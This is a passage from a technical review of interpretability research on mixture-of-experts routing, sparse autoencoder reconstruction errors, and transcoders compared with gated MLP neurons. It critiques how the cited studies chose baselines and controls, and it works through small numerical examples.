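Li and Zhou do report such a baseline for correlations. They scored the similarity of sentence pairs from a standard dataset under nine prompts, then measured how closely the sets of scores agreed. Scores from routing weights and hidden states had an average rank correlation of 0.51, which they take to mean that the two capture largely unrelated aspects of the text. But scores from hidden states under one prompt correlated at only 0.52 with scores from hidden states under another. By this measure, switching from hidden states to routing weights changes the scores about as much as rewording the prompt.

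The gain from combining the two doesn't require them to hold different information either. Averaging two imperfect measurements of the same thing usually beats either one, because their errors partly cancel. If two standardised similarity scores each correlate at a with the true similarity and at r with each other, their average correlates with it at

2a / √(2 + 2r)

On five sentence-similarity datasets with DeepSeekMoE, the hidden state and the routing weights each reached about 0.61. With r = 0.51, the formula gives 0.70, close to the 0.72 that Li and Zhou obtained. It also gives 0.70 with r = 0.52, the value for hidden states under two prompts. These estimates are rough because r comes from one dataset and the formula assumes the second prompt works as well as the first. Still, two hidden-state embeddings might have given much the same gain, and Li and Zhou's comparison doesn't include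 that control.

The two embeddings also differ in that the routing weights come from every layer, while the hidden state comes only from the last, which is specialised for predicting the next token. Li and Zhou tried to correct for this by averaging the hidden states of all the layers. That lowered the hidden-state score on the five datasets from 60.40 to 55.03, compared with 61.18 for the routing weights. But averaging combines layers that may use the same coordinates differently, whereas Li and Zhou kept each layer's routing weights separate. Concatenating a short summary of each layer's hidden state would have been a closer match to how they treated the routing weights.

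Routing weights correlated with one another across prompts at 0.63, compared with 0.52 for hidden states, so they were more stable in this respect. The early layers may explain some of this, since they probably depend less on what the prompt asks for.

### What routing patterns reveal

The choice of experts alone can carry enough information to recover most of a text's tokens. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tried to reconstruct a text from the list of experts each token used. A three-layer neural network recovered 63.1% of the tokens. A transformer that decoded 32 tokens together recovered 91.2% after training on 100 million tokens. Earlier attempts with logistic regression had recovered less.

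Expert routing has more than enough capacity to identify a token. The open model gpt-oss-20b chooses 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers, which allows 35,960 combinations per layer. That is about 15 bits per layer and 363 bits in all, while picking one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes fewer than 18 bits. The transformer decoder could also use its knowledge of English to fill gaps, so not all of the 91.2% comes from the token's own routing.

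The gap between logistic regression and the neural decoders shows that a linear readout of routing choices misses much of the information they carry about token identity. A linear probe on the hidden states might still recover that information, because token identity is a simple property that the model receives as input. It may be easy to read from the activations even though it is spread across the routing choices.

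#### Splitting the hidden state

Sharkey returned to the question with a method suited to MoE models. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, split each hidden state into a part that can affect the router at that layer and a part that cannot. If the columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the space spanned by the rows of R, then

h_vis = V Vᵀ h and h_blind = h − h_vis

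The router's scores depend only on h_vis, because R h_blind = 0. In the six models studied, h_vis has at most 1 to 6% of the dimensions of the full state.

Probes on h_vis predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, as expected since h_vis determines that choice, but predicted the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Probes on h_blind predicted the next layer's top expert 65 to 75% of the time. They also predicted the current layer's about 67% of the time, though h_blind has no effect on that choice. Each router therefore uses a different part of the state, and the rest of the state also carries information about its choice. A probe on h_vis at one layer would miss much of a token's route through the model.

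Ye and colleagues found that single experts respond to many unrelated things but that whole routes are easier to interpret. In gpt-oss-20b, they grouped tokens that had the same top expert in each of layers 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with similar meanings. In another model, the colon took different routes depending on whether it appeared in a Python type annotation, before a list or in a time of day.

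Their next comparison comes close to a fair test. At each of these layers they sorted tokens into 32 clusters, using h_vis, h_blind or the full state h, and grouped tokens that fell in the same clusters at every layer. At least 95% of the groups were interpretable in all three cases, but ten tokens sampled from an h_vis group included 4.3 different ones on average, compared with 1.4 for the full state and 1.1 for h_blind. The h_vis groups brought together different words with a shared function, while the others mostly contained copies of the same word.

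Clustering on the full state evidently hides this structure, but a linear probe might not. The vector h_vis is a linear projection of h, so a probe on the full state can learn to read only that part. h_vis also has at most 32 dimensions, compared with 2,880 for the full state, and testing a random 32-dimensional projection would have shown whether the smaller size mattered. Ye and colleagues suggest that routing discards surface features such as word identity, and that this may explain Li and Zhou's gains. On this account, routing weights help because they select useful directions from the hidden state, which already encoded the information linearly.

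#### How far routing follows meaning

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, trace routing back to the hidden states. Since the router is a linear map, two similar states must get similar scores:

‖R h₁ − R h₂‖ ≤ ‖R‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

The paper proves a tighter bound using the directions in which the data vary most, and confirms in five models that similar hidden states get similar routing scores. But quite different states can also get the same scores, so routing at any one layer is a simplified version of the hidden state.

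The resulting patterns were often hard to interpret. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. In deeper layers, a model sometimes used almost identical experts while reading unrelated prompts, then different experts for each once it began to write. Wang and colleagues conclude that explaining expert specialisation is at least as hard as explaining the geometry of hidden states.

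SAEs can recover some of the routing. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) used SAE latents to predict which experts gpt-oss-20b would choose, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.73. This score balances false alarms against missed cases, averaged over experts, and has a maximum of 1. Token statistics and sparse linear probes scored lower. The router's input fully determines its choice, so the score may fall short of 1 because the SAE dropped information or because of the prediction method. Accuracy generally fell when fewer latents were allowed to be active per token, which suggests that sparsity was part of the cause.

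Lasy and colleagues also tested whether each expert covers one broad subject. They grouped all the latents into about 50 clusters by meaning, then counted how many clusters contained the 20 latents that best predicted each expert. The count would be 1 for an expert with a single subject and about 16.6 if the 20 latents were chosen at random. The average was 11.3 in the layer they tested, so each expert handled many loosely related things. A search for one concept per expert would therefore find little, even though the latents together predict the routing fairly well.

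Routing also leaves out the gates inside each expert. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selects the neurons that matter most for each subject area and tests whether routing alone could explain the differences between subjects. Suppose one subject selects 60 neurons in expert A and 40 in expert B, and another selects 50 in each. If only the numbers per expert changed, the two sets could share up to 50 + 40 = 90 of their 100 neurons. The study finds that the choice of neurons within an expert depends on the subject more than such changes in number can explain. A full gating pattern for an MoE model would therefore need the states of these neurons as well as the list of experts.

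### The comparison that would settle the matter

To test whether gating patterns hold information that linear probes miss, a researcher would need to vary only the source of the features. One set would come from the gates in certain layers and the other from the activations in those layers, for the same tokens. Both sets would have the same number of dimensions, and the researcher would train the same linear classifier on each, using the same labelled examples. For DeepSeekMoE, the researcher could compare the 64 routing weights per layer with the first 64 principal components of each layer's hidden state, for a total of 1,792 features in each set.

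Even random nonlinear features can help a linear classifier, so if gates perform better, the researcher should replace the learned gate weights with random ones as a control and test whether the advantage remains. If the claim is that gates add something to the activations, adding them should also help more than adding an equal number of further activation features.

No study appears to have run this comparison in full. Black and colleagues compared clusters by eye, Balestriero and colleagues used other groups' detectors as baselines, and Li and Zhou used hidden states from different layers. Ye and colleagues matched the layers, the tokens and the number of clusters, but not the dimensions, and didn't predict labels. Balogh's regressions matched the units and the data, but for only eight GPT-2 neurons, and on/off values and activations performed almost equally well.

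## What the reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders show

An SAE splits an activation vector x into a reconstruction x̂ and an error e = x − x̂. If the reconstruction omits information about which gates the next layer will open, that information must be in the error. Even large SAEs leave noticeable errors, and part of each error is not a linear function of the activation. This nonlinearity comes from the SAE, so we can't conclude from it that the error holds gating information that a dictionary of directions can't represent. Nobody appears to have checked whether the errors have any special effect on the model's gates.

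### Splitting the error in two

Engels and colleagues divide the error with an ordinary linear regression:

1. They collect many activation vectors x and compute the SAE's error e for each.
2. They find the matrix B that brings Bx as close as possible to e on average (the regression also has a constant term).
3. They call Bx the linear error and the remainder, e − Bx, the nonlinear error.
4. They add the linear error to the reconstruction and measure how much of the variance in x is still missing:

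nonlinear FVU = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

They applied this to public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used about 247,000 activations from 300 long texts and kept 97,000 of those activations for testing.

A linear probe on the activation x predicted the squared length of the SAE's error well, mostly with an R² of 70 to 95%, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. Predicting the whole error vector was harder, with an R² of 15 to 72%. The regression did more than undo shrinkage, which made the reconstructions about 10% too short. If that were all it did, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as x, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

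The R² for error vectors fell as SAEs grew, but in the middle layers the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant when the number of latents grew and the number active per token stayed the same. Both can be true because the nonlinear FVU is roughly the total FVU times (1 − R²). For example, a small SAE that misses 30% of the variance, with half of its error linear, has a nonlinear FVU of 15%. So does a larger SAE that misses 20%, with a quarter of its error linear. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined closely, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat as SAEs grew.

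They then tested whether the two parts differ in kind. Across 329 SAEs, the length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from x than the length of the linear error. They also took an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two parts were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each part. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five points lower for interpretability. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer features that a bigger dictionary would learn. The nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions, because adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

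Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the nonlinear error. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a slower search for the best latents cut the total FVU by 3 to 5% but barely changed the nonlinear FVU. Using the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model worked better and predicted 4 to 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error. The reconstruction x̂ from the same layer predicted 50%, but they warn that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of x̂.

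### What "nonlinear" refers to

A little algebra makes the warning exact. Since x is a linear function of itself, regressing x − x̂ on x leaves the same remainder as regressing x̂ on x, with the opposite sign:

nonlinear error = −(x̂ − the best linear prediction of x̂ from x)

The nonlinear error is the part of the SAE's output that no linear function of x can reproduce. An autoencoder without an activation function would have no nonlinear error, even if it discarded all information about the next layer's gates. The nonlinear FVU therefore doesn't measure how much gating information is missing.

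Noise can also produce nonlinear error even when the SAE identifies every feature correctly. Suppose x is a single number, the sum of a feature worth 0 or 2 and noise of −0.5 or 0.5, with all four combinations equally likely. An SAE with one latent, which is the only gate in this example, outputs 2 when x is above 1 and 0 otherwise. It always recovers the feature's value, so its error is exactly the noise. The best linear prediction from x explains only 20% of the noise's variance, so the other 80% counts as nonlinear error.

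Engels and colleagues suspect that most of the nonlinear error is "introduced error", which comes from the SAE's imperfect approximation of features it has already learned. To test this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, passed them through the SAE again and added noise at different points. Noise in the second reconstruction correlated at 0.90 with the nonlinear part of the error, while noise in the artificial activations correlated at only 0.14. A similar test on sums of random vectors didn't work, so the result may depend on the particular directions in the dictionary. If introduced error is the main source of the nonlinear error, the dictionary itself probably causes part of it, because a better search for latents hardly helped.

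Curved features are another possible source of reconstruction error. An SAE that covers the circle of weekdays with several latents may reconstruct some points on it poorly. Combinations of gates could have a similar effect if an earlier layer writes a particular vector only when two units are on and the dictionary has no latent for that vector. The regression can't distinguish any of these cases from noise or from a poor encoder.

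### Latents that are nearly always on

Some information may be hard for an SAE to represent because it is present on most tokens, whether or not a gate is involved. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, which many researchers had suspected were training artefacts. They took an SAE from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace of its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect.

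Many dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some of these quantities were simple, such as a token's position in its sentence, its part of speech, or the first letter of the tokens the model was about to favour. They are directions in the residual stream, as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, even though they violate the sparsity assumption.

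The meaning of other dense latents depended on context. One pair of latents seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along such pairs and asked a language model which latent each continuation resembled. It rated 2 to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53 to 80% when the examples came from other texts. An SAE can evidently keep a direction whose meaning no single label captures. Something else in the model must determine what the direction stands for. Gates could be involved, but the study doesn't test them.

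### How a small error flips a gate

Replacing x with its reconstruction shifts the pre-activation of a unit with weights w by −w·e. If the pre-activation was 0.10 and the shift is −0.15, the new value is −0.05 and the gate closes. This can happen even when the error e is tiny compared with x, because only its component along w affects the unit.

Lowering a ReLU unit's pre-activation from 0.10 to −0.05 flips its gate but lowers its output by only 0.10. The same shift would lower the output of a unit with a pre-activation of 1 by the full 0.15 without flipping its gate. In a SwiGLU unit, the up branch can magnify the change. If the up branch's output u is 20, moving the gate pre-activation g from 0.10 to −0.05 changes the activation from 1.05 to −0.49. Moving g from 0.25 to 0.10 flips nothing but changes the activation by more, from 2.81 to 1.05.

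Flips matter more when the switch is abrupt, as in a mixture-of-experts model. If two experts score 1.00 and 0.95 and only one can be selected for the last slot, an error that lowers the first score by 0.10 replaces the first expert's output with the second's.

### Why SAE errors do more harm than random ones

In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 Small with SAE reconstructions and found that this changed the model's next-token predictions, as measured by KL divergence, 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same length did. One possible explanation is that SAE errors disturb something the model depends on, such as its gates.

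Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that much of the gap came from comparing against random errors. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, but a random error is equally likely to point in any direction. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so typically only about 1/√768, or 4%, of a random error's length lies along any one direction. Most of the error lies in directions where real activations hardly vary, and the model may be insensitive to changes there.

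For a fairer baseline, Lee and Heimersheim used the direction of the difference between two random vectors with the same covariance as real activations. They also tried the difference between two real activations. The harm from either baseline was generally much closer to that from SAE errors. In layer 6, the first baseline nearly matched the SAEs at most sparsity levels, but the results varied considerably between layers, so a better baseline doesn't fully explain the gap in every layer.

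Lee and Heimersheim's result shows that SAE errors needn't have any special property to do this much harm, but it doesn't show how they do it or whether gates are involved. Units presumably tend to respond to directions in which activations vary, so the new baseline probably flips more gates than the old one did.

They also scaled up the errors, and the KL divergence stayed nearly flat at first and then rose more steeply. KL divergence starts out flat in any smooth model because it is at its minimum when the error is zero, so the flat start doesn't show that little happens until the gates begin to flip. While its gates are fixed, a ReLU layer's output already changes in proportion to the error.

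The plateaus suggest that SAEs miss something. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE latents, matching some of the latents' statistical and geometric properties. These behaved more like real activations than simpler mixtures did, but they lacked the plateaus that surround real ones. The paper suggests that future work look for thresholds below which a latent has no effect on the model.

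### Counting flipped gates

A direct test would be to run the model on ordinary text and record which gates are open in the next MLP layer, then replace x with the SAE's reconstruction and count how many gates change.

The raw count would mean little by itself, because any error of this size flips many gates. Take a gate that is on half the time, and suppose its original and reconstructed pre-activations are jointly normal, both with a mean of zero and a correlation of ρ. The expected share of flips is then

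P(flip) = arccos(ρ) / 180°

with the angle in degrees. If the SAE predicts the pre-activation as well as its output allows and leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, ρ is √0.8, or about 0.89, and 15% of the states flip. With 5% unexplained, 7% still flip. The count would therefore need a control, such as errors of the same length from Lee and Heimersheim's baseline. Comparing linear and nonlinear errors of equal length would show whether the nonlinear part has any particular connection to gates.

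An unusually high number of gates could flip without the flips causing the damage. In a ReLU model, researchers could test this by multiplying the reconstructed pre-activations by the original gates, which would give the layer the wrong magnitudes but the right on/off states. If most of the damage disappeared, the flips would be its cause. The reverse test would apply the gates from the reconstruction to the original pre-activations.

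No published study appears to have counted how many gates these errors flip. Engels and colleagues measured the size of the errors and their effect on the loss, and Lee and Heimersheim measured changes in predictions and in later activations. A count would be useful for the end-to-end SAEs that Lee and Heimersheim also examined. Researchers train these SAEs to preserve the model's predictions, and their errors can be large yet do little harm. The count would show whether those errors also flip fewer gates.

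### Adding products of latents

An ordinary SAE adds up its latents' directions, so it has no separate way to represent an effect that occurs only when two latents are on together. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add products of latents to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ aᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼ bᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖ cᵢⱼₖ

Here zᵢ is the activation of latent i, aᵢ is its usual direction, and bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼₖ are directions for pairs and triples of latents. The product zᵢzⱼ is nonzero only when both latents are on, so the decoder's output can depend on combinations of the dictionary's gates. Koromilas and colleagues confine the interactions to a small shared subspace to limit the number of parameters. The encoder is the same as in an ordinary SAE.

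If missing products caused much of the reconstruction error, adding them should reduce it. Across four language models and three types of SAE, adding them raised the error slightly in seven of the twelve comparisons, lowered it slightly in three and left it unchanged in two. Products that don't fit in the small subspace might still matter, but these results provide no evidence that they do.

The individual latents did become more informative. When the researchers used the single best latent to predict labels such as a news story's topic or a review's sentiment, the average F1 score was about eight points higher with PolySAE than with ordinary SAEs. But most of the ordinary SAEs gained more than PolySAE from using five latents instead of one. The table gives average F1 scores for the top-k SAEs on two of the models, with the five-latent scores calculated from the reported gains.

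| Model | Latents used | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| GPT-2 Small | 5 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

With five latents, most of PolySAE's lead on GPT-2 Small disappears, and on Gemma the ordinary SAE does better. Much of the information was already in the ordinary SAE, spread over several latents. A linear probe on the latents would have picked it up, but someone examining one latent at a time would have missed it.

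Some of the learned products are easy to understand. For example, the product of a latent for "star" and one for "coffee" responds to "Starbucks". A language model rated 70,000 pairs and gave 12% of them the top score for interpretability. Koromilas and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small toward such combined concepts more reliably than with an ordinary SAE. However, the steering added only the two latents' usual directions, so it didn't test the product terms.

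#### A larger gain, mostly from a linear path

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) reports a much bigger improvement. Claflin trained an SAE on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B together with two extra paths from the latents to the reconstruction, one linear and one that multiplies pairs of latents. The reconstruction error was 41.3% lower than with an SAE alone (0.162 versus 0.275). In the abstract, Claflin also reports a 51.6% reduction in KL divergence and concludes that ordinary SAEs miss how features combine.

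The linear path alone reduced the KL divergence by 50.9%, and the path with products alone reduced it by 8.6%. Together they reduced it by 51.9%, so adding the products to the linear path gained only one percentage point. In an earlier version, in which Claflin trained the extra paths after the SAE, the linear path accounted for 95.5% of the correction.

A linear path can't represent interactions. If it receives the same active latents as the decoder, the two could be merged into a single decoder with the same output, so the gain must come from training. Otherwise, the gain could also come from latents that only the extra path can use. The baseline may also have been weak. Claflin trained on 5 million tokens, about a thousandth of what the Gemma Scope SAEs received. The paper mentions another ordinary SAE with a loss of 0.136, lower than the combined model's 0.162, though the two may have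 had different settings.

#### Zero error does not identify the features

Even an SAE that reconstructs a vector perfectly may not reveal what the vector represents, as the XOR example showed. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when vectors all lie along one line, infinitely many top-k SAEs can reconstruct them perfectly, and two of these SAEs may use almost perpendicular sets of directions.

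For example, an SAE could represent a vector v as the sum of two vectors tilted 80° away from it on opposite sides. Their sideways parts cancel, but each must be about 2.9 times as long as v. Removing one of the two latents therefore leaves an error with more than eight times the squared length of v. A researcher who removed latents one at a time might conclude that the model depends on a delicate combination of two features, when the model has only one feature, v.

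### Separating presence from strength

Several dictionaries treat whether a feature is present and how strong it is as separate questions, much as a ReLU unit has a gate and a magnitude. The gated SAE of Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, computes each latent as

f = 1(p > 0) · ReLU(m)

where p decides whether the latent is on and m sets its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to p, so it no longer pushes strengths down. In typical settings, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents to reconstruct activations as well as ordinary SAEs did. Correcting the strengths of an ordinary SAE after training gave only a small part of this gain, so the gated version must also have learned better directions.

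In the standard design, p and m read the same direction in the activation and differ only in scale and offset. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also let them read different directions, which gave slightly worse results. This suggests that one direction is enough to tell whether a feature is present and how strong it is. They ran this comparison on the MLP activations of a one-layer GELU model, which has no up branch. In a GLU layer, the gate and up weights of most units are nearly perpendicular, so the result might differ there.

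A binary dictionary discards activation strengths altogether. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) set every active latent to exactly 1 in SAEs and transcoders, mostly on the small model SmolLM2-135M. Reconstructions got worse, and so did the language model's predictions when it used them. If on/off states held nearly all the information, both should have worsened only slightly.

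When Quirke and colleagues weighted latents by how often they fired, the binary latents were no easier to interpret than the continuous ones. They were easier to interpret without the weighting, which removed the advantage because the binary dictionaries had more latents that fired extremely often and made little sense. In one binary transcoder, the most frequent latent fired on over half of all tokens, while no latent in the continuous version fired on more than 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information normally held in weak activations had moved into these frequent latents.

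In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with binary latents on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They report no significant difference in reconstruction error from other methods, but their table supports this better for top-k SAEs than for ordinary ReLU SAEs. In layer 9 of the smaller model, the errors were 0.006 for the binary autoencoder, 0.004 for the top-k SAE and 0.0002 for the ReLU SAE. In layer 14, they were 0.04, 0.03 and 0.00003.

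Binary latents can also represent a feature's strength indirectly. If one latent turns on when the strength passes 1 and another when it passes 2, the pair records roughly how strong the feature is. Similarly, Cho and colleagues combine several binary values into one number before decoding. With four bits per number, which allows 16 levels, the error in layer 11 fell by 40%, from 0.0110 to 0.0066. The accuracy of a binary dictionary is therefore not evidence that strengths are unimportant, because some of its latents may be recording them.

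## Comparing learned dictionaries with the gated neurons they approximate

An SAE can reconstruct a vector accurately without capturing how the next layer uses it, whereas a transcoder has to predict the MLP layer's output. In the earlier SwiGLU example, the unit's up branch is 20 and its gate pre-activation moves from 0.10 to −0.05. If two inputs differ only in this way and the unit's weight vectors all have length 1, an SAE that reconstructs one input as the other is off by 0.15. A transcoder that predicts one input's output for the other is off by 1.54, so its squared error is about 100 times as large. A transcoder is therefore a fairer test of whether a dictionary can learn what gates do.

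Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether transcoders learn the neurons of the layers they approximate by comparing the latents of 13 public transcoders with those neurons, in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Many of the most active latents were near copies of single neurons. The rest mostly matched the layer's computation poorly, though some detected specific concepts that no single neuron detects.

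### Two effective encoders for each neuron

A transcoder latent reads from one direction (its encoder) and writes to another (its decoder), while a GLU neuron reads from two directions (w_gate and w_up) and writes to a third (d). To compare them, Shabalin and Piotrowski find the single input direction that a strongly active neuron responds to.

Strong activations mostly have a clearly positive gate value g. SiLU(g) and GELU(g) are then close to g itself, so the activation is nearly a product of two linear functions of the input:

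a ≈ g · u = (w_gate·x)(w_up·x)

The gradient gives the direction in which a rises fastest:

∇a ≈ u·w_gate + g·w_up

If g and u are similar in magnitude, the gradient points along w_up + w_gate when u is positive and along w_up − w_gate when u is negative. These directions are the neuron's effective encoders. When u is negative, the activation is also negative, so its magnitude grows in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the neuron writes −d.

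For example, suppose a SwiGLU neuron has w_gate = (1, 0) and w_up = (0, 1). At x = (3, 3), its activation is about 8.6, and moving x roughly along (1, 1) raises it fastest. At x = (3, −3), its activation is about −8.6, and moving x roughly along (1, −1) makes it more negative.

The approximation is worse when the branches are unequal. At x = (6, 1), the gradient is about (1, 6), which is 36° away from (1, 1). In the 300 neurons that Shabalin and Piotrowski checked in three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average gradient at high activations roughly matched the effective encoders. The scheme leaves out weakly negative gates, which Kong and colleagues found important for grammar. The gate is open for both effective encoders and only the sign of u distinguishes them, so a gating pattern based on the sign of g would not separate them.

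A *neuron feature* is a transcoder latent whose encoder matches one of a neuron's effective encoders and whose decoder matches the same neuron's output weights. Both matches must have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. In Gemma 3 4B, a random direction's best match among a layer's 20,480 effective encoders would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.09.

### How much of a transcoder consists of neurons

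The table shows how common neuron features are, in percent, in seven of the transcoders. The first two columns of figures describe one layer, two thirds of the way through the model, and use a threshold of 0.6. The last two are averages over each half of the model and use a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Latents, one layer | Activations, one layer | Activations, first half | Activations, second half |
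|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9 | 57.9 | 27 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9 | 63.8 | 22 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6 | 73.7 | 12 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1 | 82.8 | 22 | 55 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5 | 47.1 | 26 | 14 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8 | 57.7 | 46 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4 | 64.9 | 24 | 34 |

Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary, but on average they fire more than ten times as often as other latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neuron features account for over half of all activations in late layers. This holds for most of the transcoders in the single layer. With the stricter threshold and the longer stretch of layers, it holds for seven of the 13, and the neuron features' share of activations ranges from 14% to 59%.

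A neuron feature also tends to switch on when its neuron is strongly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski took latents whose decoders matched a neuron's output weights and tested how well the neuron's activation predicted whether the latent would fire. The median ROC-AUC was about 0.98 or higher when the latent's encoder also matched the neuron with a cosine of at least 0.7. It was about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, when the encoder cosine was between 0.3 and 0.5.

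The match is looser in the other direction. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the median neuron feature fired only about a third as often as its neuron, even when the neuron was counted only if it was among the 32 most active. The feature therefore has its own threshold and stays off in many of the contexts where the neuron is on.

SAEs find some of the same neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on the MLP output in that layer and compared each latent's encoder and decoder with the neurons' output weights. About 4% of latents matched a neuron at a lenient threshold of 0.5, and they accounted for 19% of activations. A transcoder with the same number of latents and the same sparsity reached 20% at the stricter threshold of 0.7.

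### Accurate outputs and accurate predictions

If strongly active neurons are already good features, a researcher might not need a transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by keeping only the top k neuron activations for each token and setting the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, this changed the model's predictions a great deal and gave an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The likely reason is that Gemma 3 normalises the MLP's output, so dropping many small activations changes the scale of everything that remains.

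They then trained a linear map to correct the pruned output. With this map, the neurons changed the model's predictions less than transcoders did across models, as measured by KL divergence, but their FVU was still higher. Adding a second linear map from the layer's input lowered the FVU, in most comparisons to below that of the transcoders, but didn't improve the KL divergence.

Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that transcoders learn some structure that improves reconstruction but hardly affects the model's behavior. However, they trained the neurons' correction partly to reduce KL divergence and describe no such correction for the transcoders. Some of the neurons' advantage may come from this extra training.

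Another experiment tied a transcoder's gates to the model's by assigning each latent to one neuron and letting it switch on only when that neuron was among the most active. This transcoder had a higher FVU than an ordinary one in the same layer (0.221 versus 0.195) but a lower KL divergence (1.15 versus 1.29). A transcoder that started training from the neurons' weights, without this restriction, had an FVU of 0.209 and a KL divergence of 1.16. The improvement in predictions therefore seems to come from the neurons' directions, and restricting the gates did little harm.

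### Matching the layer's slopes

Two functions can give the same outputs on a set of examples and still depend differently on their inputs. Suppose a unit computes g·u, and g and u are equal throughout the training text. A replacement that ignores u and computes g² makes no errors on that text. But at g = u = 2, the unit's output has a derivative of 2 with respect to both g and u, while the replacement's output has a derivative of 4 with respect to g and 0 with respect to u.

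The Jacobian is the matrix of all such slopes, from every input coordinate to every output coordinate. For a ReLU layer it is W₂ D(x) W₁, so it depends on the input only through the gating pattern. For a GLU layer, it is

J(x) = W_down [diag(σ′(g)·u) W_gate + diag(σ(g)) W_up]

and for a transcoder it is the sum, over the active latents, of each decoder direction times the transpose of its encoder direction. Comparing the two matrices tests whether the dictionary's switches have the same local effect as the layer's gates.

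In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The neuron features alone reached the same value, and the other latents alone only about 0.05. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, the top-k neurons, without any trained correction, scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than transcoders.

The neurons have a built-in advantage here because their slopes come from the MLP's own weights. The cosine also weights all input directions equally, including those along which real activations barely vary. A latent that gives the right output on real text but has the wrong slope in one of those directions therefore scores lower. The result is good evidence that most non-neuron latents don't copy the layer's mechanism, but weaker evidence that they misrepresent its behaviour on ordinary text.

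### Which latents come back after retraining

A latent that depends on the random starting weights is unlikely to describe something specific in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random start, and counted a latent as shared if the other transcoder had one with a similar encoder and decoder. The table shows the counts, in thousands, for top-k transcoders in the same layer.

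| Latents in the dictionary | Shared latents | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| 256 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 22.0 | 11.5 | 10.5 |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of shared latents. Neuron features made up 78% of the shared latents in the smallest dictionary and just under half in the largest. Many of the other latents had hardly learned anything. At a width of 262,000, the median cosine between a latent's encoder and its random starting value was 0.48 for non-neuron latents and close to zero for neuron features.

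JumpReLU transcoders, the type used in Gemma Scope 2, gave a different result. With 262,000 latents, about 67,000 were shared between runs, but only 13,000 were neuron features. Most of the active non-neuron latents had also moved well away from their starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain this large set of reproducible non-neuron latents, and its existence limits their claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the MLP. But a latent could also recur because it describes a pattern in the training text rather than something in the model.

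### What single neurons miss

Sparse probing tests how well a few units detect a labelled property. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 yes/no tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment, programming code and toxic language, and trained logistic regressions on a few neurons or a few transcoder latents. In nine comparisons, the best single neuron had an average AUC between 0.84 and 0.88, 0.03 to 0.07 higher than the best single latent. With 16 units, neurons still scored higher, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. A linear readout of gated activations thus did well on these tasks, and using transcoder latents instead did not improve the results.

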